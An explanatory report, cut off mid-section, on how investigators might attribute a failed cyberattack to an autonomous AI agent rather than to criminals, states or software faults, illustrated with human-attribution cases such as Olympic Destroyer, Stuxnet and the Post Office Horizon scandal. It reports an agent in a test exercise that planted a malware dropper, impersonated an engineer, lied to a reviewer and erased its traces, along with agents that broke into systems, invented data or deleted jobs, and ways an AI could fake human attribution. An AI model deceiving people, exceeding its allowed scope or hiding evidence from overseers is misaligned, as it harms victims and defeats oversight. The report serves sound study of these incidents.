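# Attributing a failed attack to an autonomous misaligned AI rather than to humans or software faults

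## What has to be established after a failed attack, and the possible culprits

In computer security, attribution means finding out who or what is responsible for an attack. Until recently the answer was always a person or a group of people, unless the apparent attack turned out to be a fault. Now that some AI systems can break into computers by themselves, investigators may have to decide whether an attack came from criminals, a government, somebody using an AI as a tool, or an AI that nobody told to attack anyone. Attribution matters most when the attack might be part of a takeover attempt, meaning an effort by an AI to gain power that people could not take back. As of December 2026 nobody has confirmed a takeover attempt, but there have been a number of narrower incidents, most of them in the summer of 2026.

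One of these began on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An account named miraholt31 submitted a pull request, a proposed code change, to myNetwork, a free network-scanning program. The project's maintainer decides whether to merge such changes. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, posted a warning that this one hid a malware dropper, a small program that installs malicious software. miraholt31 replied that the code was harmless. A second account, in the name of a German engineer called Lena Brandt, agreed and pressed the maintainer to accept the change. Demir began to doubt himself but stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

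At that point, the people targeted had only some code, a comment thread and two account names. Demir thought his opponent was a human hacker. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters (2026). That was a reasonable guess, but the evidence he had also fitted several other explanations.

### The candidate explanations

Criminals are the obvious suspects. They want money or access they can sell, and malware in a widely downloaded program would give them access to many machines. A state could want the same access for espionage or sabotage. Tampering with software to reach the people who use it is called a supply-chain attack. The SolarWinds campaign of 2020 was a supply-chain attack that gave Russian spies access to US government networks. A security researcher told Reuters of at least one earlier attempt, similar to the one Demir encountered, in which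 hackers tried to trick an open-source maintainer into accepting malicious code.

Most of the other explanations involve an agent, which is an AI model run in a loop with tools. The model reads a task and writes an action, such as a command to run or a web page to open. A program, often called a harness, carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which uses it to write the next action. This can go on for hours without a person choosing any of the steps. The operator is the person or organisation that set the agent running.

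An operator may use an agent as a weapon, in which case people decide to attack and software carries out much of the work. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers used a system called exploit_agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites, among other cases, an earlier one in which a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly thirty targets.

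The operator may also be innocent, because an outsider has hijacked the agent. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the outsider plants text in material the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows it as an instruction. In an example from Chocron and colleagues, a browsing agent reads such text and starts copying data out of somebody's system. The victim cannot tell from the loss whose agent was responsible, let alone who wrote the text.

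Faulty or badly configured software can produce activity that looks hostile even though nobody intended harm. Chocron and colleagues describe a price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's servers because of a wrong setting. Malfunction is at first a strong explanation for a sudden flood of odd traffic, but a weak one for myNetwork, because a simple fault is unlikely to produce a hidden dropper and a fictitious German engineer who vouches for it.

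Another possible culprit is an agent that recklessly pursues a task somebody legitimately gave it, and attacks the victim's system only because doing so helps it complete the task. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advisory to companies, points out that a "rogue" agent of this kind need not have malicious intent; it may only be pursuing its assignment by methods outside its authorised scope.

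Finally, an agent may pursue a goal that neither its developer nor its operator gave it. A takeover attempt would most naturally fall into this category, although an agent could in principle also seek lasting power as a means to an assigned task. Reckless agents and agents with their own goals are both misaligned, because misalignment includes means as well as ends that developers and operators did not intend and would reject. They can be hard to tell apart because, on long tasks, agents may adopt intermediate goals that their operators never specified, and an observer who sees only the attack cannot distinguish these from final goals.

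### Actor, control and cause

The question "Who did it?" was ambiguous even before AI agents existed. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible. In its hypothetical example, George, who is in Greece, takes over an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas and uses it to attack a US Defense Department machine in San Francisco. George belongs to a Russian crime group whose head recently had dinner with a friend from the Russian security service. The friend mentioned having problems with activity at a Defense Department facility in San Francisco. Investigators could trace the attack to the Arkansas computer, or even to George, and still not know whether the Russian state was involved.

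When an AI may have taken part in an attack, three findings need to be distinguished. Actor attribution establishes who or what carried out the actions. Control attribution establishes whether a person directed the attack and, if so, who. The causal explanation establishes why the actor did it, for example because of a fault, a hijacking, reckless pursuit of a task or a goal of the agent's own. Lin notes that errant behaviour is of little interest in traditional attribution unless it results from foul play. That is reasonable for human intruders, because someone who breaks into a computer step by step normally means to. With agents, intention can't be inferred from the act, because the same model under the same operator can send the same malicious code for several different reasons.

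In the myNetwork case, the actor and who controlled it are known, but the cause is less certain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, contacted Demir and told him that both accounts belonged to an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. AISI was operating the agent for a hacking exercise and had not directed it at myNetwork or at any real person. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) concludes that the agent was trying to complete its assigned task, but describes the evidence on whether it took the situation for a fictional test as mixed. OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, instead describes a system that "malfunctioned", and names AISI rather than Anthropic as the AI's developer.

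AISI could answer questions that Demir could not because it had the transcript, a record of one agent run that contains its inputs, reasoning, actions and the results returned. The reasoning is the model's chain of thought, text that it writes before it acts or answers. Investigators may also want to run the model again, which requires its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers of the strongest commercial models generally keep those to themselves. AISI ran the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from other systems. The sandbox separated them from the rest of the institute's infrastructure, but the institute had deliberately given them internet access, so the agent reached GitHub without escaping the sandbox.

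Investigators may also know that an AI carried out an attack without knowing who, if anyone, controlled it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion on July 16, 2026. It had detected an autonomous attack but did not know which model was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI connected the activity to its own agents. Chocron and colleagues say such gaps arise because the victim sees what the agent does, while the company running the model sees the model's inputs and outputs, logged under a customer's account.

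Even when the operator is known, their control over the agent can vary. Alston & Bird consider how the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires knowledge or intent, would apply. A user who orders an agent to hack is guilty in the ordinary way, with the agent as the tool. If the user gave only vague instructions to an agent with known hacking abilities, a court might have to consider how foreseeable the break-in was. If the agent did something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated, prosecutors may struggle to find anyone with the necessary intent.

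Some decisions can be made before all of this is established. Lin argues that the kind of attribution worth seeking depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. GitHub could suspend the fake accounts for deceptive behaviour regardless of who was behind them. Punishing somebody requires control attribution. To prevent a repeat, investigators need to know the cause, because fixing a bad configuration won't correct a model's tendency to deceive.

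### How sure investigators have been in recent cases

Confidence about who acted can differ from confidence about why. The clearest evidence is in *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, November 2026), in which two Georgetown University criminologists rated documented incidents on each separately. The actor rating is their confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions. The causal rating is their confidence in the stated reason, and it is "high" only with a controlled comparison or independent corroboration. The table gives a selection of the ratings.

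| Incident | Actor | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | High | Medium (contested) |
| Four Anthropic hacking exercises that reached real systems | High | Medium (revised) |
| AISI's tests, including myNetwork | High | Medium |
| OpenAI agent that searched for leaked access keys, then invented data | High | Low |
| Agent inside Anthropic that deleted other jobs | Medium | Low |
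| Pricing agents that colluded in academic experiments | High | High |
| Blog post attacking a software maintainer | Low | Low |

Thirteen of the sixteen entries in the full list have a plain "high" for the actor. Only the pricing research, where academics could vary the conditions and watch what changed, has a "high" for the cause.

Anthropic's exercises show that the causal explanation for an attack can change while the other findings stay the same. The company's Claude models attacked real organisations during exercises that were supposed to be closed. Nobody doubted that Claude had carried out the attacks. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents more to the harness and operational mistakes than to the models' alignment, partly because the models' reasoning described the situation as a simulation. By September, it had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards finding that the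 situation was a simulation. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore treat a chain of thought as an account of an action, which may be unfaithful, and not as a report of motive.

The thirteen high ratings make identifying the actor look easier than it is. Lemieux and Abouzeid left out human-directed misuse and incidents known only from the press, and they learned of most of the remaining cases because a developer had searched its own records and published the result. An attack from an unknown source is much harder to attribute. The closest example in their list is the blog post, the only case from ordinary deployment. An agent published an attack on a maintainer who had closed its pull request, and its anonymous operator later came forward. The actor rating is still low, presumably because knowing the operator doesn't establish how much the agent did unprompted. Their definition includes the word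 "autonomous", so the actor rating partly depends on who was in control.

### What failure does to the evidence

A failed attack is in one respect easier to investigate than a successful one, because the defenders still run their own systems. Demir opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment, and Reuters later corroborated the exchange from archived GitHub messages and emails. If an intrusion succeeds, the attacker may control the machines that hold the logs, and after a successful takeover there might be nobody left to investigate.

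However, the traces may not stay intact. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent replaced its malicious code twice after critics caught it, and rewrote the history of its changes to erase the evidence. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent also passed the code off as an accidental leftover from private testing. AISI and GitHub later removed artefacts the agent had left on the site. This was good for users, but it means the public page is no longer the full record.

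A worse difficulty is that a failed attack stops before the stage that would have shown its purpose. If the maintainer had merged the myNetwork code, it would have compromised anyone developing the program and anyone who later downloaded its installers. An analyst with only the code would reasonably have inferred a broad campaign by criminals or a state, and could not have discovered the agent's actual plan, which was only to take over a machine inside its test exercise. The developer had no connection with the test, but their email address used a domain that also appeared in the test network's records, and from this the agent wrongly concluded that the infected software would reach a machine there.

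Here the visible attack looked bigger than its aim. A takeover attempt that defenders stopped at an early step would look smaller than its aim, since a stolen password or a fake account looks like petty crime whatever was supposed to come next. An expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped control, suggests treating disproportion as an anomaly in itself, such as an extremely sophisticated attack on a target with minimal defences. That helps only if the sophistication is visible before the attack ends.

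The absence of harm is also a poor guide to what the attacker wanted. Lemieux and Abouzeid observe that the myNetwork attack failed only because a human refused to merge the code. Some failed attacks are never investigated because, as Lin points out, nobody investigates errant behaviour without a clue that it has occurred. AISI's clue came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving its systems through the anonymity network Tor. The institute had no monitor built to watch the agents as they worked.

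These limits make the lack of any confirmed takeover attempt less reassuring. The known incidents of 2026 point to more mundane explanations. AISI's agents were trying to solve an exercise, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on a hacking benchmark, although investigators disagree about what the break-in was meant to achieve. But if an attempt got no further than a fake account, a company could have recorded it as ordinary fraud, though nothing published so far suggests that this has happened. Transcripts are the records most likely to settle the question, and the victims do not have them.

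## How investigators identify human attackers

Investigators of an ordinary break-in start with damaged machines, log files and perhaps a copy of the malicious code, but nothing as informative as a transcript. From this evidence they try to identify the person or organisation responsible. Anyone who suspects an AI of a failed attack has to do the same work, if only to rule out criminals and states. Some of it depends on human habits that an AI agent does not have.

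### From traces to a named attacker

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty on a technical, an operational and a strategic layer, rather than a technical problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. The layers have no fixed order, because findings on one raise questions for the others.

On the technical layer, analysts ask how the attack worked. They usually start from an indicator of compromise, such as a suspicious internet address or a file that matches known malware, and reconstruct how the intruder got in and what happened next. The hackers who broke into the security company RSA, for instance, sent an email titled "2011 Recruitment Plan". An employee retrieved it from the junk folder and opened the attached spreadsheet, which contained the malicious code.

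At the operational layer, investigators ask what kind of attack it was and who could have carried it out. Building Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, required detailed knowledge of the plant's machinery, four or five previously unknown software vulnerabilities and a place to test the malware. Rid and Buchanan conclude that few governments, and probably no other groups, could have done this.

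At the strategic layer, senior analysts and political leaders ask who is responsible, why they did it and how to respond. They are also supposed to challenge the conclusions they receive, if necessary by having a separate team repeat the investigation. Failed attacks are especially hard to interpret at this stage. A minor power cut could be a deliberate warning, a failed attempt at a much larger attack, or an accident during reconnaissance. After hackers disabled 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, its executives suspected that the attackers had also tried, and failed, to sabotage oil production.

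Uncertainty usually grows as investigators move from the technical to the strategic layer, because code rarely reveals a motive, so they need other sources. In the late 1990s, spies broke into US government networks in a campaign named Moonlight Maze. A military task force combined the forensic data with intercepted communications and human informants, and searched old overhead images of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. The US needed these sources to attribute the campaign to Russia with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan infer that states are better at attribution than companies. Attacks by AI agents may be a partial exception, since the company that runs the model may hold records that no intelligence agency has.

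Investigators tend to devote more resources to attacks that do more damage, so a failed attack may never be thoroughly investigated. Rid and Buchanan point out that a company may ignore an intrusion that did no obvious harm, or improve its defences without trying to find out who was responsible.

Rid and Buchanan also count communication as part of attribution. In 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described the Aramco attack in a speech and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later, without offering evidence that connected the two. Twenty months later the Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers for other intrusions, and listed the victims and what the officers had taken from them. They prefer the second approach because detail makes an accusation more credible, allows outsiders to improve on it and helps other potential victims. But publication can also reveal secret sources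 and warn the attackers. When the security company Kaspersky published a report on a Spanish-language spying operation, the operation shut down within an hour.

### The Diamond Model

Many analysts connect separate clues using the scheme in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013). In the definition that Carreon (2018) quotes, an intrusion consists of events, each with four core features: adversary, infrastructure, capability and victim. The adversary uses a capability, such as malware, over some infrastructure, such as a rented server, against a victim. Analysts use the features they know to find the others, which they call pivoting.

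Rid and Buchanan describe a good example, although they do not present it as an application of the model. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike started with the handle "cpyy", which appeared in several breaches. Registration data connected the handle to a man named Chen Ping. Chen's online photo albums included a folder called "office", and details in the pictures led the researcher to a building in Shanghai, the headquarters of a Chinese military unit.

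The model also divides the adversary into whoever conducts the attack and the "customer" who benefits from it, according to maxwellcti's study notes, *THM*. If a criminal orders an AI agent to break in, the criminal is the adversary and the agent is a capability. An agent that attacks without instructions is itself the adversary, and there may be no customer. The other corners of the model can look identical in both cases.

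### Testing rival explanations

Analysts easily become attached to their first idea and collect evidence that fits it. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to counter this. The analyst makes a table with a column for each reasonable explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, then judges how well each piece fits every explanation. Even striking evidence doesn't help the analyst choose between explanations if it fits them all equally well. Heuer compared such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but doesn't identify the illness.

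The analyst then tries to eliminate explanations and favors the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more supporting evidence. Finally, the analyst checks how much the result depends on a few pieces of evidence that could be wrong or planted. The method ranks explanations but does not calculate their probabilities.

Investigators who compare possible explanations can't identify one that nobody listed. If the myNetwork maintainer had compared only criminals and states, one of them would have ranked highest, and the answer would have been wrong.

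### What "high confidence" means

Intelligence agencies report their conclusions on two scales. As ODNI's *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017) explains, words such as "likely" express how probable something is, while low, moderate or high confidence describes the evidence, reasoning and precedents behind the judgment. (ODNI is the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies.)

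Sophos, a security company, has adapted the intelligence confidence scale for attribution. High confidence generally requires good, consistent reporting from multiple sources, few gaps and assumptions, and little chance of deception, but the judgment can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough. Low confidence, in the usual intelligence wording, means the information is scant, questionable or fragmentary.

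Even when the attackers are human, investigators can be more confident about who they were than about what they hoped to achieve. In the US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) had high confidence that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, had released stolen Democratic Party data. All three also judged that President Putin had wanted to improve Donald Trump's chances, but the NSA had only moderate confidence in that judgment, while the CIA and FBI had high confidence.

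These labels are less precise than they may seem to outsiders. The 2007 directive requiring confidence statements never defined the levels, according to a 2019 paper released five years later (National Intelligence University, 2024). All agencies emphasised the quality of sources, but only some also considered assumptions, the difficulty of the question or possible deception. Many analysts apparently defaulted to "moderate". Lemieux and Abouzeid use similar words in their ratings but define them differently again, so their "high" for an AI incident is not equivalent to an agency's "high" for a Russian one.

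### Sony Pictures, 2014

In November 2014 a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace wiped computers at the film studio Sony Pictures and began publishing stolen emails, salaries and unreleased films. The group asked executives for money in an early message, and only later publicly demanded that Sony withdraw *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill Kim Jong-un, and threatened cinemas that showed it.

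On December 19, the FBI blamed the North Korean government. It said the malware shared lines of code, encryption methods and deletion techniques with earlier North Korean malware. Internet addresses written into the malware had communicated with known North Korean infrastructure, and the tools resembled those from a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters.

Several outside experts were unconvinced. Marc Rogers, a security researcher at Cloudflare, argued that malware circulates among hackers and that many people could have used the addresses, which belonged to intermediary machines. The security company Norse suspected insiders, including a former employee. Another company, Taia Global, analysed the attackers' English and thought they were more likely to be Russian speakers than Korean speakers. The early demand for money also seemed to fit a grudge or extortion better than retaliation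 by a dictatorship.

In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, said that the Sony Pictures attackers had sometimes forgotten to disguise their connections, exposing IP addresses that only North Koreans used. *The New York Times* then reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. If so, the government had much stronger evidence than it had published, and sceptics were judging only the published part, which was the easiest to fake. In 2018 the Justice Department unsealed a detailed complaint against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, which traced email and social media accounts used in the attack. Assistant Attorney General John C. Demers later announced new charges against Park and two other North Koreans (*Assistant Attorney General John C. Demers Delivers Remarks*). None of the three has stood trial, but North Korea is now generally blamed for the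 attack.

The sceptics were probably wrong, but their objections were reasonable given the evidence they could see. An AI company that attributes an attack based on private logs should expect similar doubts.

### Olympic Destroyer, 2018

In the attack on the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, somebody forged technical evidence that made the case against North Korea look almost perfect.

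Shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics on February 9, 2018, malware shut down display screens, Wi-Fi and the Games' website, so visitors could not print their tickets. At one resort it disabled the ski lifts. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, a report on Kaspersky's Securelist blog, calls what followed "attribution hell". Researchers at Cisco Talos noticed techniques also used in NotPetya, a destructive attack of 2017. Intezer found links to Chinese groups. Recorded Future found similarities to Lazarus, a hacking group widely believed to be North Korean, but declined to name a culprit. Microsoft announced that the malware used a particular exploit, then retracted the claim.

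Kaspersky's researchers found a seemingly decisive clue in the component that deleted files. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record, called a "Rich header", in the programs they produce. It lists which tools built the program and how many parts each contributed. The header in the Olympic malware was identical to one from Lazarus and matched no other file known to Kaspersky.

Other details did not fit Lazarus. The group usually protected its hidden code with passwords of more than 30 characters, whereas this malware used "123". North Korea also had little reason to disrupt a ceremony that Kim Jong-un's sister was attending. The researchers therefore checked the header against the program itself, as a second Securelist post explains. The header indicated that the programmers had used Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's tools. But the program contained a start-up routine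 that only the 2010 version produces, and it referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 was current. When the researchers built nearly identical code with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header. The attackers must have copied theirs from a Lazarus file.

The researchers also found another copy of the component, apparently compiled less than two hours after the malware struck the resort. The attackers had removed a 60-minute delay, probably to get faster results. This copy had a genuine header, apparently because the attackers forgot to add the fake one in their hurry.

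Heuer's method shows why the perfect match turned out to matter so little:

| Evidence | If Lazarus did it | If somebody imitated Lazarus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar file-deletion code | Expected | Expected |
| Identical header | Expected | Expected |
| Header contradicts the program | Hard to explain | Expected of a careless copy |
| Later copy has a genuine header | Hard to explain | Fits a rushed job |
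| Password "123" | Out of character | No difficulty |
| Kim's sister at the ceremony | Hard to explain | No difficulty |

Lazarus could in theory have planted flawed evidence against itself, but Kaspersky found this unlikely because the plan would have depended on researchers being skilled enough to expose the forgery. According to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*, a Kaspersky researcher said in a presentation that the company had "100% confidence this is not Lazarus Group". Ruling out Lazarus did not identify the attackers. Some of their methods resembled those of a Russian group, but Kaspersky could not tell whether that was another false flag, meaning evidence planted to make someone else look responsible.

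Kaspersky has given two accounts of its suspicions. In its technical post, it wrote that the match "felt like a false flag from the beginning". Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* reports that researchers had preliminarily concluded that Lazarus was responsible. If the second account is right, experienced analysts believed the forgery until they had reasons from outside the code to doubt it.

In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six GRU officers over a series of attacks, including this one. The Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) links the attack to the ban on Russian athletes competing under their flag after a state-sponsored doping scheme. No court has tested the charges. SecurityWeek reported that the UK's cyber security agency also attributed the attack to the GRU with high confidence. Axios (2018) warned that wrongly blaming North Korea could have led to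 sanctions or even war.

### Which clues still work against an AI agent

All this evidence was about human attackers. If the attacker may have been an AI agent, some of these clues lose most of their value, and others still help but only with a narrower question.

Of the clues used to identify human attackers, working hours lose the most value when the attacker is an AI agent. The Chinese officers indicted in 2014 switched off part of their infrastructure at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, in line with office hours in Shanghai. An agent doesn't need breaks, so its active hours may reflect when somebody started the task, or nothing at all. Activity confined to office hours would suggest that a person was approving the agent's steps, but Rid and Buchanan warn that attackers can easily fake such patterns.

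Language is also weak evidence of an attacker's identity. Kaspersky suspected that native speakers wrote the Spanish-language malware, partly because it contained slang that foreigners would rarely know. Current models write fluent slang in many languages, and the myNetwork agent presented itself as a German engineer. Investigators may still learn something about the operator from the language settings of the computer that ran the agent, unless the agent changed them.

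Reused code can link an attack to its makers. Analysts concluded that the makers of the spying program Duqu had access to Stuxnet's source code because the two programs shared parts that were not widely available. This kind of evidence becomes ambiguous when AI agents write the code. An agent can write fresh code for each attack, and strangers who use the same model may get similar programs, so similarity could point to the model instead of the person using it. A model trained on published malware reports might even reproduce a known group's techniques without anyone intending a forgery. Code that was never public remains a good clue, because the attacker must have had access to it.

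Reused infrastructure still helps investigators find the operator, since somebody usually pays for the computers and accounts an agent uses. It is less reliable for linking attacks to each other, because unrelated customers can run agents through the same cloud company and one agent can open new accounts for each job. Investigators also cannot tell from a server whether its owner ordered the attack.

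Investigators used to be able to rule out many suspects by the skill an attack required. If an AI agent can find vulnerabilities and write exploits, a small group or a single careless operator may manage what once required a government. Stuxnet would still be hard to repeat, because its makers needed physical equipment and secret knowledge of the target as well as programmers.

The choice of victim helps investigators identify human attackers. Stolen card numbers suggest criminals, and stolen military plans suggest spies. An AI agent, however, may choose a victim for reasons that make sense only within its task. The myNetwork agent picked its target because of an email domain that also appeared in its exercise. No theory of criminal or state interests would have predicted that, but investigators who knew the exercise could recognise the connection. An agent's mistakes may therefore reveal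 more than its choice of victim, though only to someone who can compare them with its instructions.

Motive is even weaker evidence. It helped clear North Korea in 2018 because analysts knew something about its interests. They have no comparable knowledge of what goals an AI agent might have, and almost any valuable target also has human enemies. The lack of an obvious human beneficiary is a reason to consider an AI, but it isn't good evidence that an AI acted alone.

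Human sources and intercepted messages are probably the most reliable evidence. A state or criminal group that orders an attack has to communicate, and somebody may overhear it or talk. If an agency with good access to a suspected group finds no sign of planning, the group becomes a less likely culprit. Employees of the operator can explain what they told the agent to do, but they can't say with authority why it did something else.

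### False flags in both directions

An AI that wanted to avoid suspicion could imitate a human attacker without copying a Rich header or framing a particular country. In the myNetwork case, the fictitious accounts were enough to convince Demir that a person was behind them, and nothing published suggests that the agent was trying to frame anyone. An agent could also copy the working hours, slang and borrowed code of a known group, all of which public reports describe in detail.

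Human attackers could also try to look like an AI. They could leave machine-like comments in their code, work at a speed no person could match, or plant invented reasoning text on a server. The easiest deception would be to order a real agent to carry out the attack and then claim it had acted on its own, which might also be more useful to an operator facing prosecution. Investigators who believed this claim would correctly identify the AI that carried out the attack but miss the human who directed it.

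The Olympic forgery failed because the attackers changed one record and overlooked another that contradicted it. Investigators of a suspected AI attack can look for similar contradictions, for example between the operator's account of the AI's instructions and the AI company's logs. This comparison is most useful when the suspect could not have altered both.

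## Past cases in which faults and attacks were mistaken for each other

Investigators agreed that the Olympic malware was an attack and disagreed only about who had sent it. In other cases, people were wrong about whether there had been an attack at all. Saboteurs have made their work look like bad engineering, and innocent people have gone to prison because of faulty software. The best-known cases all predate AI agents, but some of the same mistakes could happen again.

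### Centrifuges at Natanz

Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz used the IR-1, a centrifuge of an old European design that often broke. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited the plant, put the failure rate at up to 10% a year, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that Iran kept the plant running despite these failures by using a protection system that isolated any centrifuge that started to vibrate. Staff were used to seeing isolated centrifuges, which appeared as grey dots on the control room's screens.

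Between November 2009 and late January 2010, Iran disconnected centrifuges in 11 of the 18 cascades (linked groups of 164 centrifuges) in one part of the plant. *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an extract from a book by the journalist Kim Zetter, describes the cause as a mystery, apparently to Iran's technicians as much as to the inspectors. Outside experts mostly assumed mechanical trouble. One draft study concluded that the plant was performing too badly to rule out sabotage, according to Ploughshares' *Iranian Technical Difficulties Raise Questions About Enrichment Capabilities* (2010), a digest of that day's news. But in March, Albright and Walrond (2010), in *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program*, still asked only whether Iran was repairing the machines or moving them to another site. The trouble also looked less serious because output of enriched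 uranium was rising.

The plant had been under attack for years. The earliest known version of Stuxnet closed valves so that gas pressure rose inside the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop during the attack so the operators saw nothing wrong. Langner notes that the code also stopped before the damage became catastrophic, since hundreds of simultaneous failures would have led engineers to look for a common cause. A later version sped up the centrifuges for 15 minutes, waited about 27 days, slowed them for 50 minutes, and then repeated the cycle. According to The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), the United States and Israel developed the malware, and one of the planners expected that the Iranians "would blame bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence".

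The mistake lasted about three years. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues report in *Stuxnet 0.5* that someone submitted a copy of Stuxnet to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. In 2010 a small Belarusian company came across the later version, which spread more aggressively. It then took months of work to connect the code to the broken centrifuges.

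The code itself linked the malware to the centrifuges at Natanz. One attack routine returned the motors to a normal frequency of 1,064 hertz, which a government official had given in 2008 as the IR-1 centrifuge's design frequency. Another raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz, close to that at which the aluminium rotor would fly apart. McDonald and colleagues later found that the early version searched for equipment labels in the format Natanz used and checked for cascades of about 164 centrifuges.

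This is excellent evidence of what the attackers wanted to damage, but weaker evidence that they caused that winter's breakdowns. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controllers Stuxnet looked for. Langner, who had no doubt about the target, warned that the 2009 problems could in theory have had a completely different cause. The accounts also disagree on the date. Officials told the *Times* that the malware disabled nearly 1,000 centrifuges in the weeks after its discovery in summer 2010, whereas the inspection data show a loss of about that size the previous winter.

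A related piece of sabotage stayed hidden for much longer, with no published analysis until April 2026. Symantec's *Fast16* describes malware from around 2005 that tampered with computer simulations of nuclear explosions. Once the simulated uranium core reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre, the malware lowered the calculated pressure, so a design that worked might appear to fail. The attackers added support for an older version of the simulation software after a newer one, which suggests that the engineers blamed the software and went back to the old version, though what they believed is partly guesswork. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* points out that switching computers would not have helped either, because the malware had spread across the network and every machine gave the same wrong answer.

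### The Post Office and Horizon

In Britain, the Post Office made the opposite mistake for about twenty years, blaming people for software faults. Self-employed sub-postmasters run most of its branches. The Law Gazette reports that by 2000 every branch had Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office usually held the sub-postmaster responsible, and it prosecuted many of them itself for theft, fraud or false accounting. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at about 1,000.

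Many of the shortfalls existed only in the Horizon software. In one example from the High Court's *Alan Bates and Others v Post Office Limited* (2019), a sub-postmaster recorded a transfer of £8,000 in cash to an outlying branch. The screen failed to clear, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The branch then seemed to be £24,000 short. The Post Office usually replied to such complaints that Horizon was robust and that other branches had no trouble with it. But a fault that appears only under unusual conditions won't affect most branches, so the lack of trouble elsewhere was weak evidence that the sub-postmaster who complained had stolen money.

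The sub-postmasters could not check this, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records. Fujitsu kept internal logs of known errors, and its engineers could alter branch accounts remotely, although the Post Office had long denied that they could. Many sub-postmasters also thought they were the only ones with a problem, and some say that Post Office staff told them so. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven of them in 2009, but the error logs and the engineers' evidence reached court only after about 550 claimants sued.

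By then, experts for both sides agreed that Horizon had contained numerous bugs. The judge, Mr Justice Fraser, compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". The Court of Appeal's *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021) decided the appeals of 42 people whom the Post Office had prosecuted between 2003 and 2013. The Post Office had charged Hamilton with theft even though its own investigator had found no evidence of it, and dropped the charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting. The court quashed 39 of the convictions and upheld the other three because those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon's figures. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

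Not all of this was a mistake. Williams, the chair of the public inquiry, speaks of "misplaced reliance" on Horizon's accuracy in *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*. But Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025) reports that he also found some senior people knew about the bugs and "maintained the fiction" that the data was always accurate. The BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports that more than 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

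### A water pump and a morning of outages

On November 8, 2011, a pump burned out at a small water district near Springfield, Illinois. A technician checking the control system's logs found a login from a Russian internet address five months earlier. Two days after the failure, the state's intelligence centre reported that hackers had stolen passwords from a software supplier, broken into the system and destroyed the pump by switching it on and off. The Department of Homeland Security repeated the claim in its own intelligence reporting. The state's report leaked, and newspapers described the failure as possibly the first foreign cyberattack to damage an American utility.

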